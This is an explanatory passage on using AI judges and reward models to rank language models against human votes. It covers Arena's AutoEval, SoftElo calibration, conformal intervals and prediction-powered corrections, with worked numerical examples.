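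In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users chose it in 41%. Sun and colleagues relied on the judges to decide which report was more correct, so the gap may partly reflect the judges' mistakes. But if the judges were right, they agreed less with users because they noticed errors that users missed or didn't care about. A company that wants its customers to like the reports should then trust the users' votes, while one that will base decisions on the results has good reason to prefer the judges.

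## Arena AutoEval: training and calibrating a judge to predict human votes

General-purpose language models often predict users' votes poorly, and collecting enough votes to rank a new model takes days. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses as its judge a reward model trained on the site's votes. It can rank a new model in under an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

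### From reward model to ranking

After training the reward model on millions of votes, Arena ranks a new model in four steps:

1. Arena samples requests from current comparisons on the site, along with the answers other models gave.
2. The new model answers the same requests, and its answer takes the place of one of the two originals.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and the difference between the scores becomes a "soft vote", a probability that people would prefer the new model's answer.
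4. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to these soft votes together with the human votes on other models.

Suppose the new model's answer scores 2.1 and its opponent's 1.7. The difference is 0.4, so

soft vote = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.60

The new model gets 0.60 of a win and the opponent gets 0.40. If the differences on two more requests are −1 and 2, the soft votes are 0.27 and 0.88, and the new model has a total of 1.75 wins out of three. Against a single opponent, that is a lead of about 58 points. Counting only who won would give it two wins out of three and a lead of 120 points, because a narrow win would count as much as a clear one.

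Human votes determine the opponents' scores, but none of those votes involve the new model. If the reward model overrates the new model's style, the calculation can't reveal the error until people vote on the new model's responses.

### The test on later models

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released after that date. The model's ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes, and most of its scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the human-based ones. Arena also compared more than 40 models in pairs. AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the human-based scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

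Testing on later models is a good design because the reward model can't have learned voters' opinions of them in advance. But the figures are little evidence of how well it ranks models with close scores. If the correlation is a Spearman's rho over 40 models, a typical model could still be about two places off at 0.98. Arena's top ten models span only 26 points. If they were evenly spaced, 24 of their 45 pairs would be within 10 points of each other, and Arena reports no accuracy for pairs that close. Arena notes that even human votes can't separate two models less than 5 points apart.

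Arena also reports that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. If a language model matched 65% of votes, the reward model would match 73% to 75% if the gain is in percentage points, and about 70% to 72% if it is relative. All three language models are older than the current leaders. The reward model also had an advantage in the comparison because it had trained on the same kind of votes.

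Arena describes human preferences as a moving target and trains on a mixture of old and recent votes. The published test extends at most about three months ahead, so it can't show how quickly an ageing reward model loses accuracy.

Arena itself built the judge, chose the measures and supplied the votes used as ground truth. The result therefore shows only how well AutoEval predicts the preferences of Arena's visitors. There is some outside evidence for images, since Arena's image reward model, trained on more than 3 million pairs, beat the next-best model of its type by over 9 points on Meta's MMRB2 benchmark.

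A fast judge could also make it easier to pick a variant that scored well by luck, the central problem in earlier disputes over Arena's private tests. A developer who can score 50 variants in a day will tend to choose one that the reward model overrates. Arena ran its test before it launched AutoEval, so the results don't show what happens once developers tune their models to AutoEval's scores.

### Matching probabilities to votes

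To check whether soft votes match the way people vote, a researcher groups comparisons by the judge's probability and measures how often people agreed with the judge in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the judge's probability and the rate of agreement, weighted by group size.

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, show how to calibrate an ordinary language model as a judge. Their method, SoftElo, starts with a judge that rates both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The judge sees the answers in both orders, and s is the average lead of answer A. Then

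chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × s))

β determines how much confidence a given lead deserves, and it must be fitted to human votes. Across eight judges, the values that best fit votes on 55 Chatbot Arena models ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. With a β of 0.5, a lead of 1 point means a 62% chance of winning the human vote, and a lead of 4 points means an 88% chance. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, a β of 1 gave an expected calibration error of 14 percentage points, and fitting β to the votes reduced it to 3.

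Ties complicate this, since about 40% of the human votes were ties. Suppose people vote for a tie on 40% of requests and prefer model A on three quarters of the rest. If we leave out the ties, A wins 75% of the time and leads by 191 points. If we count each tie as half a win, A's win rate is 65% and it leads by 108 points. The judge's probabilities are therefore correct only for a particular way of counting ties. Arena also points out that a tie can mean either that both answers were good or that both were bad.

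Kargi and Salinas leave ties out when fitting β because including them nearly halved β and raised the average error of the models' scores by about 7 points. The human scores they want to predict still count a tie as half a win.

### A good ranking with the wrong distances

Calibration matters most for the score gaps between models. When Kargi and Salinas reduced each judge's scores to win, tie or loss, the judges still ranked models well, with a Spearman's rho between 0.87 and 0.98. But the models' scores were off by 46 points on average, with the weakest quarter of models 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. JuStRank's decisive judges also exaggerated the gaps between models.

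SoftElo feeds the probabilities into the Bradley–Terry fit instead. This cut the average error to 17.9 points and left the order of the models almost unchanged. To make the test fair, Kargi and Salinas left out all human votes on a model when predicting its score.

They attribute the gain to using the size of each lead, but one of their tests casts doubt on this. When they counted every win as 75% of a win, however large the lead, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for SoftElo in the same test. They chose the 75% after seeing the results, which favours the simpler method. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from making the judge less certain overall, and little from separating narrow wins from clear ones.

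Panels of judges have the same problem. Taking the majority vote of all eight judges gave an average error of 56 points, worse than the 48 points of a typical single judge, because majority votes are even more decisive than a single judge's verdicts. Averaging the eight calibrated probabilities reduced the error to 16 points.

### Prediction intervals from past errors

A developer also needs to know how far off a new model's score could be. Resampling the judge's verdicts gives a standard error, but this covers only chance variation in which requests were sampled. It stays small even if the judge overrates the model on every request.

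SoftElo therefore looks at how wrong the judge was about earlier models, using a method called split conformal prediction. For each earlier model, one takes the gap between its judge-based and human-based scores and divides it by the standard error of the judge-based score. With 27 earlier models and a target of 90%, q is the 26th smallest of these ratios. Then

interval = judge-based score ± q × standard error

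If q is 3.2 and a new model has a score of 1,480 with a standard error of 12, the interval runs from about 1,442 to 1,518. The guarantee assumes that the new model is like another random draw from the same population. Its ratio is then equally likely to hold any of the 28 ranks among all the ratios, so the chance that it is among the lowest 26 is 26/28, or 93%.

The table gives the average error and the typical width of the 90% interval for half of the judges.

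| Judge | Error with win, tie or loss | Error with SoftElo | Width with win, tie or loss | Width with SoftElo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 | 17.1 | 261 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0 | 13.6 | 212 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.9 | 24.5 | 249 | 133 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 132 | 78 |

SoftElo's intervals contained the human-based score 92% to 96% of the time, so they were as reliable as claimed on these data. Even the narrowest interval is nearly three times as wide as the range of scores among Arena's top ten models.

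The guarantee fails when the new model isn't like a random draw from the earlier ones. Kargi and Salinas tested this by applying the q from their main dataset to other datasets. The 90% intervals contained the human-based score only 71% of the time on a more recent set of Arena votes, and 82% of the time on votes from a French-language site. Recalculating q for the new data raised both figures to about 94%, but that requires human votes on a range of models from the new population. Reusing the old β did little harm, so a judge's probabilities can remain usable on new data even if its intervals are unreliable.

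In a test closer to everyday use, Kargi and Salinas calibrated on models that had appeared before a cutoff date and predicted the scores of later ones. Coverage averaged 93% over three cutoff dates. All three were in May 2025, so the test provides little evidence about models that arrive a year later.

The 90% is also an average over all models. The intervals could be right for every model in the lower three quarters of a list and for only 60% of those in the top quarter, and still reach 90% overall. This is somewhat concerning because SoftElo rated the strongest quarter 24 points too low on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants also breaks the guarantee, because the chosen variant is no longer a random draw.

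Some judges' scores contain too little information. On the French site, β fell to 0.13 for Qwen3-32B, whose preferred answer changed with the order of the answers on 47% of comparisons. SoftElo still reduced the average error there by pulling all the models closer together, but rho fell from 0.81 to 0.58. A developer can detect order effects without human votes, but needs some to check whether larger leads mean more agreement with people.

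### Correcting many verdicts with a few human votes

Once a few hundred people have voted on the new model, there is a way to correct the judge without assuming that it errs as it did on earlier models. Prediction-powered inference combines a small random sample of human votes with a large number of judge verdicts:

estimate = people's win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on the other comparisons − judge's win rate on the comparisons people voted on)

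Suppose people and a judge both compare models A and B on 400 requests, and the judge alone compares them on another 10,000. On the 400, people prefer B 52% of the time and the judge prefers B 59% of the time. On the 10,000, the judge prefers B 58% of the time. The judge overrates B by about 7 points, but this error is in both of its win rates, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that the 400 requests were slightly more favorable to B than usual. With a λ of 1, the estimate subtracts that point from the human win rate of 52%, giving 51%.

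The weight λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the judge's verdicts count. Its best value depends on how closely the verdicts follow the votes. If the verdicts match the votes on 320 of the 400 requests, the best λ is about 0.59.

| Method | B's win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 verdicts | 58% | ±1.0 points (ignores bias) |
| 400 human votes alone | 52% | ±4.9 points |
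| Corrected, λ = 1 | 51% | ±4.4 points |
| Corrected, λ = 0.59 | 51.4% | ±3.9 points |

The estimate from the judge alone looks the most precise and is the only one that shows a clear winner, but its margin of error doesn't include the judge's bias. With the best λ, the 400 human votes give an estimate about as precise as 615 votes would on their own. The method works only if the comparisons people vote on are a random sample, so votes collected only where two judges disagree would give a wrong correction.

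### Corrected rankings

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) extends this to whole rankings. Its method uses the corrected win rates to compute a set of possible ranks for each model, much like Arena's rank spread. With enough data, there is a chosen probability, such as 95%, that every set contains its model's true rank.

The test covered 12 models from Chatbot Arena, using 6,336 comparisons at a time, with human votes on all the comparisons as the reference. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most likely rank was wrong for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding 990 human votes, or 15 per pair of models, reduced this to three. GPT-4 alone had produced narrower sets of possible ranks, so its rankings looked more certain even though they were wrong more often. Combining human votes with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus worked better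 than human votes alone, but adding the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did not help.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the correction to sites like Arena, which show some pairs of models more often than others. The method divides each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair, so a vote on a pair with a 2% chance counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 20% chance. Each pair also gets its own λ, which shrinks towards zero if the judge doesn't help with that pair, so with enough data, adding the judge never makes the ranking less precise than using human votes alone.

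Human votes can be scarce even on Arena. Sargent and colleagues point to its October 2026 mathematics ranking, where the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29. In their simulations, the method cut the cost of reaching a given precision by up to 53%. They also prove that a site with an imperfect judge must keep showing every pair to voters at least sometimes, because only new votes on a pair can correct the judge's errors on it.

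### The limit on saving human labels

Dorner and colleagues worked out how many human labels such corrections can save. If the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited,

largest share of labels saved = ρ²

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, with each verdict coded as 0 or 1. The paper proves that, for binary verdicts, no other unbiased method can save more if it uses a random sample of labels and no other information about the judge's errors.

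If two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. Kappa has the same value in this case, so the saving is kappa squared.

| Judge's agreement with votes | Labels saved | What 100 votes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 9% | 110 |
| 70% | 16% | 119 |
| 80% | 36% | 156 |
| 85% | 49% | 196 |
| 90% | 64% | 278 |

The best judges in Han and Kim's study matched about 70% of Arena votes when they picked a winner, so using them would reduce the number of human votes needed by about one in six. Disagreement among voters also limits the reduction. If people split 75–25 on every pair, even a judge that always picks the more popular answer reduces the number of votes needed by only 25%.

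Dorner and colleagues' main result is that the correction can't save more than half of the human labels if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers. This applies when each answer is either right or wrong, the judge accepts or rejects it, and the judge is correct at least half the time.

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. The judge helps most if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, 100 right ones. All 800 answers it accepts are then right, but so are half of the 200 it rejects. The number of labels needed is proportional to the remaining variance per answer. This is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 with it, because only the rejected fifth of the answers is still uncertain. The judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed by 44%.

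If the model is right in a share b of cases, the same calculation gives

variance with the judge / variance without it = ((1 − b) / 2) / (b × (1 − b)) = 1 / (2b)

Since b can't exceed 1, this ratio can't fall below one half. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, and a judge that is wrong as often as the model can't reliably pick them out. The judge helps even less if its own mistakes are distributed differently. A judge that wrongly accepts 50 answers and wrongly rejects 50 saves 20%, and one that accepts everything saves nothing, even though all three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time.

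The limit of one half seldom applies directly to votes on two similar chatbots, because each wins about half the time and most judges agree with people more often than that. In those cases the table above sets the limit, and that limit is even stricter for typical agreement with Arena votes.

In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that actual savings were usually below one half, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it judged. On MT-Bench, the savings from using GPT-4 as the judge came close to one half for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, savings exceeded one half only for Llama 2 7B, a model far weaker than the judges. Letting the judge state probabilities increased the savings slightly.

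Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum saving rises from one half to three quarters.

Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to methods that give an unbiased result whatever errors the judge makes on the new model. It doesn't apply to AutoEval and SoftElo, which rely on the assumption that the judge will treat a new model much as it treated earlier ones. This assumption lets both methods score a new model without any votes on it.
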